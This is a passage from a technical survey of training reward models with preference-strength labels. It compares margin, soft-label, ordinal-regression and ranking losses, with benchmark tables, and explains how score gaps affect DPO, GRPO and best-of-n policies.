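where d is the difference between the two scores and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. The gap that minimises the loss for a pair is then exactly γ · d, so the method in effect asks the reward model to reproduce the judge's score differences in new units. With γ = 0.5, a difference of one point gives a target of 0.62 and a difference of nine points gives 0.99.

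Reward models trained this way scored higher on RewardBench than models trained with the plain loss. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 65.7 instead of 63.6, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 instead of 73.3. The larger model improved by 5.3 points on difficult chat and 3.4 on safety but lost 6.1 on reasoning.

The researchers also tested best-of-N sampling, using each reward model to pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 responses to questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10.

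| Reward model | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, plain loss | 5.15 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Gemma 2B, soft labels | 5.07 | 5.11 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 7B, plain loss | 7.35 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| Gemma 7B, soft labels | 7.35 | 7.43 | 7.45 |

Quality stopped improving after 64 responses with the plain loss but kept rising with soft labels, although the smaller model started from a lower level. Sampling more responses gives more chances to find one that the reward model overrates, so this pattern fits the idea that finite targets keep a few scores from becoming extreme. The differences are small for this kind of benchmark, and an independent replication would help.

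Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from the strength information or merely from softening the labels. They lowered every DPO target by the same amount, either 0.1 or 0.2. Both versions scored 7.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.53 for targets based on strength. In this setting, uniform softening lowered the score, and varying the targets by strength more than made up for the loss.

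They also tested discarding close pairs, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of 0. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the DPO score from 7.40 to between 6.93 and 7.07. On a noisier dataset, where preference strength came from Reddit votes, it raised the score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08, below the 7.23 achieved with soft labels.

### Margins that allow for noise

A fixed margin treats a "much better" on an unclear prompt like a "much better" on a precise one. Khorasani and colleagues address this in DPO by estimating a noise scale q for each prompt. They tried two ways of combining it with the margin:

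- divide the gap by q, then subtract the margin: −log σ(g/q − m);
- subtract the margin, then divide by q: −log σ((g − m)/q).

With a margin of 3 and q = 2, dividing the gap by q before subtracting the margin means the gap must exceed 6 for the sigmoid's argument to be positive. Subtracting the margin first keeps that threshold at 3 but halves the size of the gradient there, from 0.5 to 0.25. Dividing first suits annotators who rate a difference relative to their own uncertainty, while subtracting first suits those who rate its absolute size.

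To estimate q, the researchers trained five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured each policy's gaps on the prompts left out of its training. They then trained a small network to predict from the prompt how strongly the loss should react to the difference between gap and margin, with q limited to between 0.5 and 2.

The table shows how often a reward model preferred each policy's response to ordinary DPO's on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. SimPO, an earlier method, divides each response's log-probability by its length, uses the same margin for every pair and does not use the ratings.

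| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Margins 1, 2 and 3 | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Soft labels, as in Kim and colleagues | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Divide by noise, then subtract margin | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Subtract margin, then divide by noise | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| The same, with gaps adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

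Fixed margins barely beat ordinary DPO. The best method did much better, but it combines three changes. When Khorasani and colleagues removed only the learned noise scale from the 8B version, its win rate fell from 65.3% to 56.6%, so the scale seems to help. Length also matters, given that SimPO, which normalizes for length, beat both fixed-margin versions on the larger model without using strength ratings.

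It is less clear whether q measures annotators' noise. The researchers prove that a single comparison between two responses can't separate the noise from the true gap, even when the margin is known. Several comparisons for one prompt can separate them, but only if their margins can't be explained by giving each response a fixed bonus. No HelpSteer2 prompt meets that condition, and only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts do. The estimates therefore depend on how well the network generalises across prompts, and may partly reflect how difficult a prompt was for the pilot policies.

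### The numbers assigned to the levels

All these losses assign numbers to ratings that only put preferences in order of strength. An annotator who chooses "better" instead of "slightly better" reports a stronger preference, but that doesn't imply a margin of 2, a weight of 2 or a target of 0.8. Equal spacing is particularly doubtful, since Meta's levels looked unevenly spaced, and the audit of HelpSteer3 by Khorasani and colleagues supports neither equal spacing nor reading the levels as probabilities.

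A soft label can teach the model something false when an annotator understates a preference. For example, an annotator may call a correct biography of Marie Curie only "slightly better" than one with the wrong birth year. A soft label of 0.65 then trains the model as though 35% of people would prefer the wrong date. A weight of 1 avoids this because it keeps the direction of the preference and only makes the pair count for less than pairs with higher weights.

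In practice, these numbers can be tuned, much like a learning rate, and the results don't depend on them very strongly. Tripling the margins changed the average accuracy of Meta's model by 0.1 points. Khorasani and colleagues tried five margin multipliers, from 1/3 to 1.5, and kept the one whose policy scored best on 500 development prompts.

This reply is reasonable for a developer who only needs responses in the right order. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because held-out accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward gap, and the chosen numbers mostly affect its size, so two sets of margins can give the same accuracy but very different policies. Tuning can also remove most of the strength information. For the soft-label method, Khorasani and colleagues' search selected the steepest slope available, which gives targets of 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three levels. Even a slight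 preference is then treated as almost certain, so the soft-label result in the table above provides little evidence about softer targets.

Repeated votes give developers a firmer basis for choosing soft labels. If other annotators agree 80% of the time when one person calls a response "better", 0.80 is a measured target for that level. Like a Bradley-Terry gap, it reflects how many people would agree. The extra votes cost money, but a sample of the data would be enough to set one target per level. Developers can also estimate the cut-offs between levels during training. A 2026 comparison that includes these estimated cut-offs ranks the margin, weight and soft-label losses differently from *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

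## Learning the strength scale from the data

Margins, weights and soft labels all require a developer to decide in advance how much more "better" counts than "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn this from the ratings instead. They apply ordinal regression to the score gap. This standard statistical method for ordered categories, such as star ratings, learns thresholds that divide the range of possible gaps into intervals, one for each level of the rating scale, with ties in the middle.

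### From thresholds to a loss

The model works like Rao-Kupper with more thresholds. An annotator reports the level whose interval contains the perceived gap, which exceeds a threshold t with probability σ(g − t) when the true gap is g. A level with lower threshold a and upper threshold b therefore has probability

P(level) = σ(g − a) − σ(g − b).

The top level has no upper threshold, so its probability is σ(g − a). The bottom level has no lower threshold, so its probability is 1 − σ(g − b). The loss for a rating is the negative logarithm of its probability.

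A scale from −3 to 3 needs six thresholds. Suppose they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For three pairs from the running example, the model gives these probabilities, where positive ratings favour the first response:

| Pair | Gap | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
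| A and D | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

With three levels and thresholds at −log θ and log θ, the top level has probability σ(g − log θ) and the bottom level σ(−g − log θ), so this is the Rao-Kupper model.

Differentiating the loss shows what a rating does to the scores. The push that widens the gap equals

P(any lower level) − P(any higher level).

A rating of 3 is the highest level, so its push is σ(3 − g), the same as in Meta's margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the margin is learned in training. A rating of 1 has levels on both sides, so it widens gaps below 1, the midpoint of its interval, and narrows gaps above 1. At a gap of 4 its push is −0.89, which narrows the gap, whereas a margin loss would still widen it slightly.

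Like Bradley-Terry, the model assumes the same amount of random error for every pair, so no gap can represent a preference that is both slight and unanimous. With the two biographies of Marie Curie, for example, everyone prefers the correct birth year, but only slightly. Their ratings of 1 pull the gap towards 1, where the model predicts that 18% of annotators will prefer the wrong date.

### Keeping the scale finite

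Thresholds and scores can grow together without limit. Suppose a pair has a score gap of 2, and its rating covers gaps between thresholds of 1 and 3. The rating then has a probability of 0.46. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises the probability to 0.76, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it above 0.999.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right interval, the loss has no finite minimum. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this because their loss grows with the scale. But a large network that makes several passes over a few thousand pairs can place nearly all of them in the right interval. In a run on HelpSteer3 with no restraint, the thresholds grew throughout training.

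The remedy is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Keeping the thresholds small also keeps the scores small, and both stabilized when λ was 0.1 or 1. The researchers tuned λ for each model and dataset, mostly between 0.1 and 5. So the method learns the spacing of the levels from the data, but the overall scale of the scores still depends partly on λ, which a developer chooses.

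The researchers also tried two versions of the thresholds. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for negative ratings mirror those for positive ones, so there are only three numbers to learn. The asymmetric version learns all six. A rating in favour of one response counts equally against the other, so an asymmetry between positive and negative ratings can only come from the order of the responses, for example if annotators favour whichever they read first. Symmetric thresholds are therefore a natural choice when the order is random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that annotators may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism, but that would not produce an asymmetry, because every strong rating is both.

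A third version, the all-threshold loss, treats a rating as six yes-or-no answers, one for each threshold, and penalises a gap on the wrong side of any of them. It doesn't model the probability of each rating. The printed formula seems to be off by one for positive ratings. It gives a rating of 1 the same interval as a tie and penalises a gap above the top threshold even when the rating is 3. If the code has the same error, the results below understate how well this loss can perform.

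### Learned thresholds against fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to train reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives average RewardBench scores.

| Loss | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Mistral, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 80.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 70.7 |
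| Scaled (weights) | 75.7 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| Soft label | 72.2 | 69.4 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Symmetric thresholds | 84.3 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 80.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| All-threshold | 82.0 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

Symmetric thresholds scored highest in three of the six columns and had the highest average, 78.5, compared with 76.8 for the scaled loss, 75.4 for margins and 73.8 for soft labels. On RM-Bench they scored highest in four of six settings and averaged about one point more than the margin loss.

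The clearest win, with Llama on HelpSteer2, also reverses an earlier result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss beat the margin loss on the same dataset with a much larger Llama model, while here the margin loss led by 4.5 points. But the scaled loss led in the other five columns, so the new experiment mostly agrees with the old one.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the noise between runs looks large. The Mistral and Zephyr starting points are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and should behave alike, but soft labels on HelpSteer2 gave 69.4 from one and 80.7 from the other. A four-point difference in a single column therefore means little. The average over all six columns is better evidence, and it modestly favours symmetric thresholds.

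A test with corrupted labels shows similar noise. The researchers moved ratings up or down at random by one level in 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 training pairs. The Llama model scored 84.3 without these changes and 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 with them. The researchers attribute the stability to thresholds that absorb systematic bias, but shifts in random directions aren't a systematic bias. One-level shifts also never reverse which response is preferred, so most of the information about direction survives. Annotators who consistently overstate strength would be a harder test. Replacing ratings with completely random ones did more damage, lowering the score to 80.4 when a quarter were replaced and to 75.7 when half were.

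### Fewer errors, and smaller ones

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the Llama model with one trained on the plain Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, the plain-loss model made 433 errors and the model with thresholds made 282. In these errors, the wrong response outscored the right one by an average of 3.83 under the plain loss and 0.50 with thresholds. The largest gaps were about 20 under the plain loss and 2.5 with thresholds.

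The comparison of error sizes uses raw scores, so it doesn't account for the models' different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores close together, and the plain loss has no such penalty. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without correcting any mistakes. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

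Smaller scores have some value. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 3.83 implies 98% confidence and a gap of 0.50 implies 62%, so the plain model was badly overconfident in its mistakes. But a developer could lower the model's confidence just as much by penalising large scores directly, without strength ratings.

The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but the count of 282 probably comes from a different checkpoint than the category scores. The scores reported for the symmetric Llama model imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors.

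### Predicting the rating itself

Unlike the fixed-number losses, ordinal regression can predict which rating an annotator will give. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama model predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level 85% of the time. On the 448 test pairs of HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Because the datasets differ, the lower test figures don't measure a drop from validation to test.

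The researchers asked whether a developer could get the same result by training with an older loss and then fitting thresholds to the finished model's gaps. The table shows their results on HelpSteer2.

| Training | Exact level, training pairs | Exact level, test pairs | Within one level, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, thresholds added later | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
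| Soft label, thresholds added later | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric thresholds, learned together | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Learning the thresholds along with the scores worked much better than adding thresholds to models trained with the three older losses. If zeros are as common in the test set as in HelpSteer2 overall (about 22%), always guessing 0 would give higher exact accuracy than any of the older losses. Their poor accuracy is likely due to the researchers fitting the added thresholds to score gaps on the training pairs, which the models had already seen several times and separated too widely. Thresholds fitted to new pairs might have done better.

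Those zeros also affect what the middle interval means. Wang and colleagues dropped them, but the 8,677 training pairs used here evidently included them, so the model learned its middle interval from averaged disagreements rather than declared ties.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Ordinal regression assumes that everyone means the same thing by "slightly better". *ResponseRank* assumes only that strengths within a group of comparisons, such as all those by one annotator, are in roughly the right order. The strength signal can be a rating or something the annotator doesn't report, such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

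The method sorts each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and applies the Plackett-Luce loss to that list. The items on the list are comparisons instead of responses, and each item's value is its score gap (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's). An anchor with a fixed value of 0 goes at the end of the list.

The paper illustrates this with four comparisons by one annotator and a set of possible gaps. The last column, calculated from those gaps, gives the model's probability of picking each item next from those left on the list.

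| Comparison | Response time | Score gap | Probability of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| Second | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Third | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Fourth | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Anchor | none | 0 | 1 |

The product of these probabilities is 0.043, which gives a loss of 3.15. The second and third comparisons took equally long, so their order here is arbitrary. In real training, the method puts comparisons with equal signals on separate lists.

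Without the anchor, the list would not show which response won. Subtracting 2 from every gap gives −0.3, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.5, which fits the same order equally well, even though the model now scores the rejected response higher in all four pairs. Placing the anchor last makes negative gaps less likely. When the list has only one comparison, the probability that it ranks above the anchor is e^g / (e^g + 1) = σ(g), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, so developers can also include comparisons that have no strength signal.

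The loss penalizes reversing a strong preference more than reversing a weak one. In the example, reversing the first gap from 1.7 to −1.7 raises the loss by 2.89, compared with 1.70 under Bradley-Terry. Reversing the fourth gap from 0.5 to −0.5 raises it by only 0.05, compared with 0.50, because a low value also fits a comparison near the bottom of the list. This helps if weak preferences are often mistakes, but if the strength signal is wrong, the loss gives too much weight to the wrong pairs.

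### Agreement, stated strength and response time

The researchers tested three strength signals on MultiPref. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one randomly chosen annotation per pair and discarded the 26% of annotations that were ties. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different data splits, which makes the results more reliable than those from single runs.

| Training | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
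|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Ranked by annotator agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Ranked by stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Ranked by response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Ranked at random | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Agreement is the average score of a pair's four annotations. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, with a minus sign if it favors the other response. If two annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. Ranking by agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, mainly in safety, mathematics and the Ties subset.

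This comparison is unequal because the plain model saw one annotation per pair and the agreement signal used four. But giving the Bradley-Terry loss the same information in the form of soft labels hardly helped. Soft labels based on agreement added 0.5 points and those based on the average preference subtracted 0.4, and neither change was statistically significant. So the extra annotations were more useful in the ranking than as soft labels.

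The paper also trained on subsets of the data, which allows a rough comparison, at equal cost, between annotating the same pairs repeatedly and annotating new ones. Annotating a fifth of the training pairs four times each takes as many annotations as annotating four fifths of them once. The first option, ranked by agreement, scored 37.7 on RewardBench 2, and the second, with the plain loss, scored 51.6. The smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, annotating new pairs looks like a far better use of money than annotating the same pairs again, at least at this scale.

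Stated strength costs much less to collect, but its gain of 0.6 points was not significant (p = 0.414). MultiPref has only two levels of strength, so a list could contain only two comparisons. About a third of comparisons had no partner with a different level, so they received the plain loss.

Response time was no better than a random order, and both were about five points worse than using no strength signal. The correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.05, or −0.08 within each annotator's own work. Response time was much more strongly correlated with text length, at 0.47. MultiPref's timer also covered writing justifications and giving several other ratings, so this result may not apply to an interface that records only a quick choice.

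Signal quality mattered more with longer lists. Performance rose as agreement lists grew from two comparisons to between four and five, but random lists of four did much worse than random lists of two. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement values, full-length lists performed worse than plain Bradley-Terry. Short lists are therefore safer when a developer doubts the signal.

### A measure of learned strength

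Accuracy ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores, so *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which compares only those sizes. It is the correlation, over many random pairs of items, between the absolute gap in their true scores and the absolute gap in their predicted scores. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps rise linearly with the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

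In the running example, a model that scores A, B, C and D as 3, 2, 1 and 0 has the order right, but it spaces B and C as far apart as A and B. Its distance correlation over the six pairs is 0.86. A model that doubles all the true scores has a correlation of 1, as it should. A model that reverses their signs also has a correlation of 1, although it gets every choice wrong, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

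The researchers used it in simulations, where they knew the true scores. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, and the researchers stretched or shortened the response times in each group by a different random factor. The table gives averages over 100 runs with three models of how people choose. In the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough for them to decide.

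| Simulated choices | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, *ResponseRank* | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, *ResponseRank* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Plain Bradley-Terry training already learned a good deal about distances, and a reliable strength signal improved both distances and accuracy. This improvement required grouping the comparisons. When the researchers ranked them all together despite the different speeds, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below that of plain Bradley-Terry.

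The measure is hard to apply to people's preferences because nobody knows the true scores. The researchers suggest substituting the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained on a large dataset. Other models would then rate better if they made the same mistakes as that model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps from such models matched annotator agreement poorly. A set of pairs with many votes each would be a better standard, but it would be expensive to collect.

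### A distribution of ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns the ordered levels to individual responses instead of pairs. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. These are the language model's probabilities for those digits, so the model needs no new output layer. The probability of preferring one response to another is the chance that it gets the higher rating when a rating is drawn at random from each response's distribution.

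Suppose response A has an even chance of a 7 or an 8, and B has an even chance of a 6 or a 7. A's rating is higher in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the probability of preferring A is 0.75. In the fourth, both get a 7, and the loss counts this as a win for neither. A developer could treat the remaining 0.25 as the probability of a tie, but the method trains on ordinary choices. Each response's final score is its average rating, which is 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points because it produced many equal scores.

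Choices don't fix the zero point of a 1-to-9 scale, just as they don't fix the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores. Any absolute meaning a 7 has must come from the language model's earlier training or from additional labels.

The paper adds such labels in a second method, region flooding tuning. Annotators mark responses as bad, normal or good, and training concentrates each response's probability on ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively. A simple version counts every combination of ratings within the two responses' regions equally, so for a good response paired with a bad one, it does not favor a 9 over a 7. The full version widens the set of combinations it counts so that training keeps raising the chosen response's rating and lowering the rejected one's. Pairs without quality labels can stay in the training data.

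The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than the new loss with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A test of a 7-billion-parameter model on role-playing conversations also included a margin loss. The table shows the average of four accuracy measures.

| Training | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
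| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinal ratings alone worked about as well as a margin, and the quality labels added one to two points. On general benchmarks, the labels made little overall difference. They raised the largest model's score by 0.7 points and lowered the three smaller models' scores by 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers suspect the reason is the quality of their general-purpose labels, which came mostly from an AI model with light human correction.

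The labels had a larger effect on what the scores mean. Experts picked 100 good responses and 100 bad ones, and the tuned model mostly gave the good ones scores of 7 to 9 and the bad ones scores of 1 to 3. This makes it possible to filter responses by a fixed standard, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores don't allow.

### What each method needs from its data

| Method | Labels | Main assumption |
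|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | A strength rating for each pair | Annotators use the levels in the same way |
| *ResponseRank* | A choice for each pair, and a strength signal for some | Within a group, a stronger signal means a stronger preference |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | Choices only | The language model already gives the digits a sensible meaning |
| The same, with region flooding tuning | Choices, and quality labels for some responses | Annotators apply the same standard to every prompt |

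The first assumption is doubtful for HelpSteer3, where one company's annotators mostly chose "better" and another's stayed near the middle of the scale. A single set of thresholds treats this difference between annotators as a difference between responses. Giving each group its own symmetric thresholds would add only three parameters per group and leave the likelihood otherwise unchanged. *ResponseRank* can handle the problem by ranking each group separately, but the dataset must then record who made each judgement. Each group must also contain preferences of different strengths, so the method cannot rank the judgements of an annotator who calls everything "slightly better".

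## What the choice of label changes in the trained policy

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores, while others also depend on the gaps between them. When the gaps matter, two equally accurate reward models can produce different policies.

| Use of the scores | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | The order of responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The size of each gap relative to the penalty's weight |
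| Reinforcement learning with scores normalized in groups | The relative spacing within each group |
| Trading off one prompt against another | The size of gaps on different prompts |
| Adding scores from several reward models | The unit of each model's scores |
| Filtering by a fixed cut-off | The zero point as well as the unit |

### Where the size of a gap enters

The exponential effect of score gaps under a KL penalty of weight β, described earlier, comes from a balance between score and penalty. At the best policy π, moving a little probability from B to A gains nothing, because the extra score exactly pays for the extra penalty:

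r_A − r_B = β · [log(π(A)/ref(A)) − log(π(B)/ref(B))].

Rearranging gives the policy's odds:

π(A)/π(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

At β = 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. DPO defines its score gap with the same equation, so a loss that widens the gap changes the policy directly.

Tripling every reward gap has the same effect as dividing β by three. A developer can therefore offset a uniform change in the gaps by tuning β, but not an uneven one, such as when margins widen the gaps more for strong ratings than for slight ones.

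### Normalizing scores within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The running example has an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the four scores become 1.47, 0.07, −0.21 and −1.33. Multiplying the original scores by ten would leave these normalized scores unchanged.

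Normalization preserves the relative spacing of scores within a group, so B and C stay close together and A stays well ahead. In a group of two, however, the normalized scores are always 1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that only the order of the two responses then matters.

In groups of any size, normalization removes information about how much the choice of response matters on one prompt compared with another. It can also undo the benefit of training on ties. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.01 and "green" at 3.00 as colors of the rainbow. If the group contains only these two responses, GRPO pushes towards "red" as hard as it would push towards a correct answer over a dangerous one. If the group also contains "brown", scored at 1.0, the two correct answers get almost equal advantages.

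According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), subtracting the average leaves the training objective unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. The division weights each group by one over its standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, warns that this weight can distort training when reward sizes express priorities. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing, which in effect adapts the training step size to each prompt. A developer who collects strength ratings so that serious errors count for more than trivial ones should probably leave the division out.

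### Trade-offs across prompts

If a policy could give its best response to every prompt, the order of responses would be enough to train it. Real policies have limited capacity and are penalized for diverging from the reference model, so improving the response to one prompt can make the response to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

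Suppose one policy fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another has slightly better style on two others. The second policy wins two of the three comparisons. But if the fix is worth 100 units and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, the first policy's total score is 99.6 units higher. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels out of this difference because both policies answer the same prompts.

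Whitfill and Slocum prove that preference order alone can't settle such trade-offs. Two people can agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices are identical, so any algorithm trained on those choices returns the same policy for both. When only two policies are possible, that policy can be wrong for one of them.

The proof assumes choices without noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in value between two responses can be estimated from how often people disagree about them, so enough repeated choices would solve the problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that this solution depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose that people choose each response with probability proportional to its value, instead of to e^value. Responses with values 0.2 and 0.1 then give the same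 two-to-one odds as responses with values 0.8 and 0.4, although the gap is four times as large in the second pair.

Order-only labels can also penalize a good compromise. The following numbers fit an example by Zhao and colleagues in which a policy can't tell three kinds of question apart and has to use one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | First kind | Second kind | Third kind | Total value | Comparisons won |
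|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

A reward model that gives each strategy a single score ranks strategies by how many comparisons they win, so it scores the bold strategy above the careful one. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning, resembles the careful strategy. They took 50 questions with two correct answers each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the test shows a bias against backtracking but not how much that bias would reduce accuracy.

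One proposed remedy is to have annotators declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. If differences of 0.1 count as ties in the table, and each tie counts as half a win, the careful strategy wins 4 comparisons and the bold one 3. Ties can therefore provide the missing information about strength. Another remedy is to collect a few strength judgements. With m strategies and only their order known, the ratio of the best achievable value to the value achieved grows at least as fast as √m in the worst case. A number of strength judgements proportional to log² m keeps this ratio below a constant.

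### Adding scores from several reward models

When scores from different reward models are added, even best-of-n sampling depends on the size of the score gaps. Suppose a helpfulness model scores response X higher than response Y by 1, and a safety model scores Y higher by 0.8. The sum favors X by 0.2. If a different loss had doubled the safety model's gaps, the sum would favor Y by 0.6.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks with a reward model's continuous scores. It puts all the rewards on a common scale using each one's average and standard deviation on a reference set. It measures these before training and keeps them fixed, because statistics from the current policy would drift as the policy learned. The common scale stops one reward from dominating by accident, but developers still have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

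### Pooling annotators who care by different amounts

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 3. The votes give A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The average strength is 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 3 = −0.6, which favors B. The last column shows how often a policy would produce A after training at β = 1 if it initially produced A and B equally often.

| How the labels are combined | Gap in favor of A | Share of A |
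|---|---|---|
| Votes, everyone picks their favorite | 0.41 | 60% |
| Votes, everyone picks with Bradley-Terry noise | −0.17 | 46% |
| Average strength | −0.60 | 35% |
| Average strength, after dividing by each person's usual strength | 0.20 | 55% |

In the second row, members of the majority pick A only 73% of the time, while members of the minority pick B 95% of the time. That consistency is enough to give B more votes, but its effect is limited because the minority can't pick B more than 100% of the time. If the minority preferred B by 30 units instead of 3, the average strength would be −11.4, but the votes would give a gap of only −0.25.

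*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a policy trained on pooled choices can fall short of the best average value. It finds that the guarantees are much better when the choices are noisy than when they are noiseless. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a single reward for different types of user gives a well-defined problem only if it is a weighted sum of their rewards, up to a constant. The natural choice is the average, but DPO does not maximize it.

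The main objection to averaging is that one person's 3 may not mean the same as another's. The last row of the table divides each person's rating by the strength that person usually reports, assumed here to be 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority, and A wins again. This correction is right if the minority uses bigger numbers for equally strong preferences, but wrong if it cares more, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

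Whitfill and Slocum try to use money as a common unit. They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, which made each annotation take roughly 6 to 10% longer. But a dollar is worth less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum also divide the amounts by each annotator's standard deviation, which has the same weakness as the correction in the table. They avoid weighing people against each other by making the developer's own preference the target. This suits a company deciding whether medical errors matter more than spelling errors, but not a question on which the public is divided.

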